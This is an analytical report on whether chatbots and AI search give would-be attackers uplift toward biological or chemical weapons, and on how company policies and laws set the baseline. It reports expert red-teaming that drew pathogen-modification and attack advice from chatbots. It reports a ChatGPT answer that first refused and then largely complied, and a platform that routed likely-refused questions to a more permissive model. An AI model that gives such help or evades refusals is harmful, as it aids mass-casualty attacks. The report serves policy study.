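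Repeating Active Site's trial at the same size may not show whether models help if progress is slow. Parry and colleagues report median forecasts of 7% success for the model group in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and a trial of that size would probably detect it. If the search-only rate stayed at 6.6% and the 2030 forecast was right, the trial would miss the difference about three times out of four.

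## Records of real use since chatbots spread

Participants in the written and laboratory trials meant no harm and worked on tasks that researchers had chosen. Chat transcripts, company disclosures and police files cover people who asked their own questions, a few of whom apparently wanted to hurt someone. But these records rarely show what the same person would have found with a search engine.

### Transcripts from biosecurity experts

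The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that came from experts whom AI companies enlist to look for dangerous output. The reporters also interviewed David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tested a chatbot for its maker before release. He said the chatbot explained how to alter a pathogen and then planned an attack with it, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". He did not name the company, which had made him sign a confidentiality agreement. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

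Sandbrink had predicted in 2023 that language models, unlike search engines, would do this. Relman's account also fits Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard, since the chatbot raised possibilities that Relman had not. But the chatbot was giving interactive advice, not summarizing retrieved pages. Relman could also tell good suggestions from bad ones, which the patients in the medical study by Bean and colleagues did poorly even with ordinary illnesses.

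An anonymous scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word response. He told The New York Times that the response was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the request.

This is probably the clearest public example of what people fear from AI search, but it is hard to interpret. The scientist judged a text that nobody had tried to follow. "Not entirely accurate" might mean a slip that any graduate student would catch, or a mistake that would ruin months of work. Nobody compared the 8,000 words with the papers behind them, so the example doesn't show how much work the system saved.

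Many of the other conversations came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. In one, ChatGPT declined a request because the answer would be too easy to misuse, then largely answered it anyway. Esvelt knows the field's vocabulary and has spent years probing chatbots for weaknesses, so his transcripts are good evidence of what an expert seeking dangerous output can get from a model. A beginner would ask different questions and might get vaguer answers.

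### How the companies replied

In the original article, only Google replied that the information in the transcripts was public, though SFist attributed that reply to OpenAI and Anthropic as well. Google's biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with its chatbot, Gemini, and found the information publicly available and not harmful. All three companies said the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need in order to act.

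Google's claim would be fairly easy to test. Someone who had not seen the transcripts could look for the same information with an ordinary search engine, and a specialist could record how much they found and how long it took. Sanderford's claim is harder to test because somebody would have to attempt the work, or a harmless version of it. Neither company published such a test. The reporters sensibly withheld the most dangerous details, but as a result readers have to decide whom to trust without being able to check the evidence themselves.

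The reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposals for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could follow such instructions, and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. Both he and Kuhn were more worried about experienced people. The article gives no sign that the seven experts compared the transcripts with what a search would return. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

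### What ChatGPT's users asked

On 25 July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation into ordinary users' questions to ChatGPT, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Since the summer of 2025, hundreds had asked how to make biological weapons or poisons, and some had received step-by-step guides. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI employees thought even high school biology students could follow the guides. Herald Corp, a South Korean publisher, reports a similar judgement from biology and terrorism experts who reviewed conversations.

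The *Journal*'s findings are better evidence that safeguards failed than that the users came close to a weapon. A high school student may understand a guide without being able to carry it out. In Active Site's trial, only four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks.

The number of users is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so "hundreds" is at most a few per million. That figure leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to notice, and it probably includes students, novelists and people testing whether the chatbot would refuse. No search company has published a comparable count of people who search for such information, so it is unknown whether ChatGPT attracted questions that people would not otherwise have asked.

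OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not inform US law enforcement. According to The Decoder, the company had flagged GPT-5, the model it released that summer, as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. It lowered the rating in the fall, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Frequent refusals would also hinder doctors and toxicologists, who ask about poisons every day. Herald Corp reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the *Journal* that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger".

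### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five biology cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report mostly about cybercrime, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. The users were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. All of them had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions on its chatbot, Claude.

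| Research | What Claude did | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Edited later research documents | Blocked a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and editing | Confined the researcher to weaker models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application | None, because the work aimed to weaken the virus |
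| Venom molecules for painkillers and other drugs | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Almost none |
| Redesigning toxins, mostly for medical purposes | Helped with research and progress reports | Almost none |

None of these scientists needed a chatbot to find or understand their own field's literature. They used Claude for writing, programming, analysis and planning. The cases are therefore weak evidence about search summaries and almost no evidence about novices. They fit Chan and colleagues' prediction that trained people would mainly gain speed and breadth.

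The clearest gain in speed was in the smallpox-related case. The newer model, Claude Opus 5, drafted the grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. A scientist would normally take far longer. But Anthropic does not report that Claude sped up any of the work the grant would fund.

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two older models over several weeks. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and mainly "clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Study design is not usually considered clerical work, but the overall estimate may still be right, because a researcher with a laboratory and a credible institution could presumably have designed the study without help. Anthropic does not describe how it reached the estimate, and it had no similar researcher working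 without Claude for comparison.

Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic does not say how many.

The cases are relevant to the premise that safeguards cancel any gain from a model. The scientist studying the mosquito-borne virus would normally have reached Claude through another company's platform, which served dozens of life scientists. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. These users got another language model, although a refusal had seemed likely to send people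 back to ordinary search. An isolated novice might not have access to such a service, so the safeguards may work better against the people they mainly target.

The National (2026) quoted a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic makes claims "that cannot be verified". The complaint is mostly fair, because outsiders cannot read the conversations, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish, described them as notable rather than typical, and assessed its own model's contribution. The company also used the cases to argue for giving advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, a policy it already favoured. However, it shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and affected AI companies, who may be able to check some of them. It also admitted unflattering facts, such as that Claude wrote much of the code that sent questions to rival models.

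### Criminal cases

Police and prosecutors have described chatbot use in a growing number of criminal cases, but few involve chemistry or biology. In the most relevant case, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician in 2025 and accused him of trying to extract the toxin ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches.

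This puts AI search at the centre of an alleged toxin plot, though the investigator's account doesn't separate what the man learned from each tool. OpenAI replied that he had sought information already accessible online. The company relied on public reports, so its reply was more about the topic than about the answers he received. Google said it did not have enough information to comment. The suspect was a doctor and could probably have read technical sources by himself. If the allegations are true, he resembles the partly trained people whom Chan and colleagues expect to benefit most, but there is no public evidence that he got further than he would have with a list of links.

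The first case to draw wide attention was the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. According to MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*, police said that Matthew Livelsberger, who killed himself just before the explosion, had asked ChatGPT about explosives and the laws on obtaining materials. Sheriff Kevin McMahill believed it was the first case on US soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device. He did not claim that Livelsberger needed it. Breivik had built a bomb without a chatbot, so Livelsberger may have used ChatGPT only in place of a search engine.

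The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, published *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* in October 2026. The paper reports at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The count covers plots of every kind, including an alleged plan by a Montreal teenager to attack a school.

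The number of plots involving AI will rise as more people use chatbots, whether or not the chatbots help. Suppose there are 50 plots a year and plotters are as likely to use chatbots as everyone else. If the share of people who use chatbots grows from 10% to 60%, the number of plots involving AI will grow from 5 to 30, even if no plotter learns anything that a search would not have provided. Journalists may also report a suspect's conversations with ChatGPT when they would have ignored the same questions on Google.

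In many cases the police could better compare chatbots with search, because a suspect's phone or computer may contain both a search history and chat logs, often with times attached. An examiner could see whether the person tried searching first, where they got stuck and whether a chatbot's answer got them past that point. A specialist could then check whether an ordinary search would have returned the same facts. Prosecutors have little reason to make this comparison, since they need to prove what the suspect intended and did, not which tool was more useful.

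According to ICCT, a Cambridge University project that interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, found that militants were using chatbots to improve their tactics and make their explosives more powerful. Some former members also said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, The Decoder reports, but Antonia Jülich, who interviewed them, found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional".

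Jülich recorded that a faction of the group used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film, so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eight fighters made the jump and 18 died in training. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to help little with physical skills like this. The deaths show that enthusiastic users may trust instructions they cannot carry out, but they are not evidence that AI was worse than search, because training with a video might have gone just as badly.

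Tests that imitate attackers, like the criminal files, lack a comparison with ordinary search. The watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use to 27 models, and 32% produced "genuinely usable" information, according to DW. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of requests that a search engine could have answered. When investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained help with hypothetical attacks from four chatbots, Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had any advantage over ordinary search, and the agency replied that measuring a difference in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

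### Oversight of search engines and chatbots

Even if a chatbot and a search engine gave someone the same information, the companies behind them would learn different things about that person.

| | Search engine | Chatbot on a company's servers | Model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company sees | Queries and clicks on results | The conversation, including any uploaded files | Nothing |
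| What it can refuse | Mostly pages, by removing them from results | Single requests or a whole account | Nothing, once the user has the model |
| What police can obtain later | Search history | Chat history | Files on the computer, if they seize it |
| What it tells the police unprompted | Little is public | Some cases, largely at its own discretion | Nothing |

A search query of three or four words seldom reveals why someone typed it, whereas people talking to a chatbot explain their purpose, paste in drafts and describe what went wrong. The scientist in Anthropic's toxin case told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports. The reason may have been innocent, such as protecting unpublished research, but people don't give search engines instructions like that. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company uses automated detection, enforcement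 staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources to find such cases.

An AI search summary falls between ordinary search and a chatbot. The company knows the query and the answer its model wrote, but learns little about the person's purpose unless they ask follow-up questions. It can withhold the summary and still show the links, as in ordinary search.

Police can obtain chatbot records during an investigation just as they can search histories, as the Associated Press' *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2* (2026) explains. In the Florida murder case it covers, prosecutors cited questions the suspect asked ChatGPT before and after the victims disappeared. Such records help convict people, but they prevent an attack only if someone reads them in time. Some business services store no conversations, so there is nothing to review later. Anthropic argues that providers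 need to keep at least some data to detect biological misuse.

The weakest point seems to be the decision about whether to call the police. According to Futurism's *Double Murder Suspect Asked ChatGPT How to Hide Body in Dumpster*, OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account before she carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but never notified law enforcement. Lawsuits followed. Herald Corp notes that no US law requires AI companies to disclose questions about planning an attack, so each provider sets its own threshold for reporting them.

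A low threshold for reporting users also produces many false reports. Suppose 500 people ask a chatbot how to make a poison and 5 of them are serious. Reporting everyone would give the police 5 real leads and 495 false ones, many about students or writers. If the provider could use the full conversations to rule out 90% of the harmless users while keeping all 5 serious ones, it would report about 55 people, and one report in 11 would be a real lead. A search company with only the queries probably could not sort its users nearly as well.

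Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no other private company has published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. If that is right, no search company has done so. People may be using search engines for the same purposes far more often, and the public would have no way of knowing. Alarming disclosures about chatbots have appeared recently partly because chatbot providers can see more and have begun to publish some of what they see.

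These advantages disappear when the model runs on the user's own computer, because no company receives the conversation. If the model searches the web, a search company may still receive its queries, but not the user's reasons for asking.

One of the weapons cases in Anthropic's report involved a user in China who was writing electronic warfare software and ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic presumably learned of the second model only because the user connected it to the same project. Someone who used only a local model would not appear in any provider's disclosures, and a count like ICCT's would include them only if the police seized the computer or the person told someone.

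## How laws and company policies choose the comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of novices can write a workable plan for some demanding task with the search engines of 2021, 8% can with today's search and its AI summaries, and 15% can with the best model that anyone can download. A company then trains a model that raises the figure to 16%. Success is four times as likely with the new model as with the 2021 search engines, and twice as likely as with today's search. The new model adds one percentage point over the downloadable model, a difference that a trial would need about 40,000 participants to detect reliably. The company would have to restrict its model if it used the 2021 search engines as the comparison, but could publish it if it used the downloadable model.

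Real policies differ in much the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies, which typically set ability thresholds above which a model needs extra protection. Companies vary substantially in how they turn these thresholds into tests, according to Gupta and colleagues.

### Baselines with a date

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured added risk against what people could already do with resources such as "search engines and textbooks". It left other companies' language models out of this baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company could point to the others' dangerous models to justify its own. The baseline could still move if dangerous information became more widely available or defences improved, and a model might then need less protection.

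Anthropic also didn't treat new information as dangerous by itself. It thought Claude 2, its model at the time, sometimes gave information that people could not easily find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add significant risk.

By May 2025, Anthropic had added a date to its comparison. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared full access to a model with "2023-level online resources", for attackers who had funding and up to a year but started without specialised expertise. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that this comparison was hard to make in practice.

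Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic does not specify a baseline for this help. It revised the second threshold, for novel weapons, in May, according to its change log (Anthropic (2026)). A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

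The lack of a baseline in the threshold for known weapons currently makes little difference, because Anthropic already treats several of its models as past it. GovAI, a research centre, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company commits to keeping its protections at that threshold whatever its competitors do. The missing baseline would matter more if Anthropic wanted to show that a new model was below the threshold, since the company could then choose what to compare the model with.

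Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model has "high" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats compared with "tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent this rating as a precaution.

A fixed date keeps newer models out of the baseline, but nobody can give trial participants the web of 2021, so researchers use the current web and block AI summaries. A 2021 baseline also counts anything published since 2021 towards uplift. If a 2024 article explains a technique clearly and a model repeats the explanation, the user is better off than in 2021, although anyone can now read the article. Even an ordinary search engine of 2026 could show uplift without a language model. The comparison therefore measures how much easier the task has become overall, and the model may account for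 only part of that change.

### Amazon's "public tools"

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that provides "material uplift beyond what is available through public tools or research" and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon sets no date for the public tools and research used in this comparison.

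The words "interactive" and "public" in Amazon's threshold both matter for search. An AI search summary that takes no follow-up questions is hardly "interactive", so on a literal reading it could never cross the threshold, however useful it was. "Public" is ambiguous because free chatbots and downloadable models are public tools too. If Amazon included them in the baseline, its threshold would rise with every competitor's release. For Amazon's own trial, Gupta and colleagues listed internet search, open literature and community forums as examples of the baseline, which suggests that the company does not currently include those chatbots and models.

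Amazon judged Nova 2.0 Lite to be below the threshold after an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants. The company made the model generally available, with stronger filters and monitoring for radiological topics, where the study had found uplift.

| Company rule | Compared with | Other AI models in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Search engines and textbooks | No |
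| Anthropic, May 2025 | Online resources of 2023 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | A world with the best AI models of 2023 | Those of 2023 or earlier |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021 | Those of 2021 or earlier |
| Amazon | Public tools or research | Unclear; its trial used a search engine |

### How the law treats public information

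California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

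An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Under that wording, a developer could hardly have relied on a paper that only a virologist would know how to find. SB 53 does not mention an ordinary person, so a developer has a better argument that such a paper makes the information public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the version that legislators passed in 2025, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it and the harm was foreseeable and preventable. A summary that only saved an attacker some reading might not have met that test. New York has since rewritten much of the act to resemble California's SB 53, so disputes over SB 53's wording may well recur in New York.

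Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code describes the risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. This fits the worry about summaries better than SB 53 does, because a model can lower a barrier without revealing anything new. The code's description doesn't exempt public information, but it also doesn't set a starting point for measuring the barrier.

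For security, though, the code does compare models with one another. It exempts a model from the commitment to protect against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This is reasonable, because nobody needs to steal a model when they can download a more capable one.

### Whether a summary is "substantially similar" to its sources

SB 53 does not define "substantially similar", and whether a public source qualifies probably depends on how much work the model has done. If the model condenses one public review article into a page, the article is a substantially similar source on almost any reading. But a deep research system might draw on 40 papers from several fields, resolve their contradictions and put the results in order. Every fact in its report may then be public even though no public document resembles the report.

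The word "form" supports treating the long report differently, because legislators who cared only about the facts could have stopped at "publicly accessible". The exclusion also refers to "a source", which might suggest a single document, but that argument is weak because California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural.

A developer could borrow the US test for classified compilations. Even a long report would then count as similar to its sources unless it revealed a new connection between them. As in secrecy law, the test would not account for readers who could not have combined the sources themselves.

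The exclusion is probably best read as covering short, faithful summaries and leaving long syntheses in doubt. Interactive advice is the hardest to fit within it, because when a model explains why a particular user's experiment failed, no public page contains that diagnosis, even if a textbook contains the general principle.

The exclusion also keeps other models out of the baseline, as Anthropic did in 2023. A developer can't defend an answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot, an AI Overview or a downloadable model would have given it too. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers text that a chatbot wrote and someone posted on a website. The website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so model-written text could gradually enter the baseline this way.

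### The marginal risk framework

Some developers argue that other models belong in the baseline, especially developers of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. They often rely on the idea of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave it its best-known form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which sets out six steps for judging a claimed danger:

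1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including work on biology, and found that most had skipped some of them. The criticism was fair, since the 2023 classroom exercise with chatbots, for example, had no search-only group and so could not satisfy the fourth step. The framework also requires people to consider defences, which a trial of written plans leaves out.

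One objection is that the fourth step puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a danger. Trials in this field are small and expensive, so evidence of a danger is often missing because no one has tested for it. Kapoor and colleagues do ask for a statement of uncertainty, but a company can provide one and release the model anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, would put the burden on the developer. It recommends basing each decision on demonstrated safety and the context of the release, and giving no weight to precedent.

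Another objection is that if the existing risk is already too high, showing that a model adds little to it does not make the total acceptable. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, makes a related point about Anthropic's early policy, which sometimes defined acceptable risk relative to the risk without AI instead of setting an absolute limit.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a fairly demanding use of marginal risk. Before releasing its Inkling models, the company asked whether they would add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. It considered it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities, and also examined whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use. In one study, it retrained the models to bring out their worst abilities, which matters because, as Hendrycks, Henderson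 and colleagues point out, people can modify open-weight models however they like.

### Beam and Kimi K3

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents the company's first open-weight model and rates its risk as "Limited" in both biology and chemistry. Under the company's framework, this rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance in favour of attackers, and does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models. The scores on four sets of biology questions show how much the rating depends on that comparison.

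| Questions about | Human experts | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 60% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 50.5% |
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Beam scored well above the human experts on all four. It scored about the same as Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, on two and clearly lower on the other two. The comparison with humans is approximate because some of the expert figures come from people who answered only questions in their own field. High scores also don't show that a novice could do anything with the model. But if Reflection AI had set its threshold at expert performance, Beam would have exceeded it.

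The company also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten could use only Beam and ten could use only Kimi K3, and each had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a virus that had once caused a pandemic. A specialist graded the plans on 14 weighted indicators and on how far each plan got through the necessary stages. The trial involved no laboratory work.

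The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group would have averaged about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and treats it as only one piece of evidence, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

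The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. If ten similar people with a search engine had all scored zero, the person with 56 points would have looked like a possible case of serious uplift. Adding such a group would have required ten more five-hour sessions. The sample is also too small to rule out rare successes with Beam. If no one in a group of ten does well, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

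The models are harder to compare because they refuse requests at different rates. On a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 and most of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. If the version of Beam in the trial refused as often, its users may have scored badly because it refused to help them. Someone who downloads the model could retrain it to stop refusing, so the trial may have understated how much Beam could help a determined user.

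For chemistry, Reflection AI relied on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and an outside evaluation. Beam scored 62.4% on the test, towards the lower end of the compared models' range of 58.6% to 78.2%. The company reports no chemistry trial with human participants.

### How the baseline shifts

Reflection AI compared Beam's biology scores with those of twelve open-weight models, including one from Thinking Machines' Inkling family. Thinking Machines had cleared that family for release because it seemed to add little to earlier open-weight models. The Inkling model scored 55.5% on the virology questions, higher than either Beam or Kimi K3, so including it made the comparison slightly easier for Beam to pass.

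Suppose companies treat a new model as a material risk only if it is more than 1.25 times as helpful to an attacker as the best model already available. Five companies then release models in turn, each 1.2 times as helpful as the last. All five pass, although the fifth is 2.49 times as helpful as the best model available at the start. If each release had been compared with that original model, the second would have failed because it was 1.44 times as helpful.

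If "helpful" refers to the success rate, and 40 in every 1,000 people would have succeeded at the start, about 100 would succeed after the fifth release. No company would have broken its rule, and probably none would have noticed the change in a trial. Detecting the first step, from 40 to 48 in every 1,000, would take about 10,000 people in each group.

Defenders of marginal risk reply that a release cannot add what is already freely available. If the fourth model is online, withholding the fifth prevents only the increase from 2.07 to 2.49, and anyone denied the fifth can download the fourth. RAND's 2004 uniqueness test for maps relied on the same reasoning. This reasoning is mostly right for a company deciding about one model, because restricting a model weaker than a dozen free ones would inconvenience students and doctors while barely affecting an attacker.

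The reply is weaker when the new model is easier to use. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. A model with the same knowledge that needs less computing power could reach people who could not have run the older ones, so test scores alone would understate what its release adds. The reply also takes the earlier releases as given, although each developer can foresee that others will cite its model as a precedent. *Beyond the Binary* notes that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months, so releases that each add a little can follow each other quickly.

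A baseline fixed in the past and one that includes current models are useful for different decisions. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines and disease surveillance needs to know the total increase in risk since some fixed date. A company deciding whether to withhold one model needs to know how much misuse that would prevent, given the models already available. If the government used only the company's comparison, it would miss most of the increase.

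Anthropic has moved some way towards the second comparison. In 2023 it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Its 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without adequate protection, because its own models would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and to press the US government to act. In 2026 it argued that the combined risk from all developers is what matters, and that if only careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

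A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if it finds it chose the wrong comparison. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the spread of open-weight models cannot be reversed, so a model that should not have been released remains part of the baseline for judging every later release.
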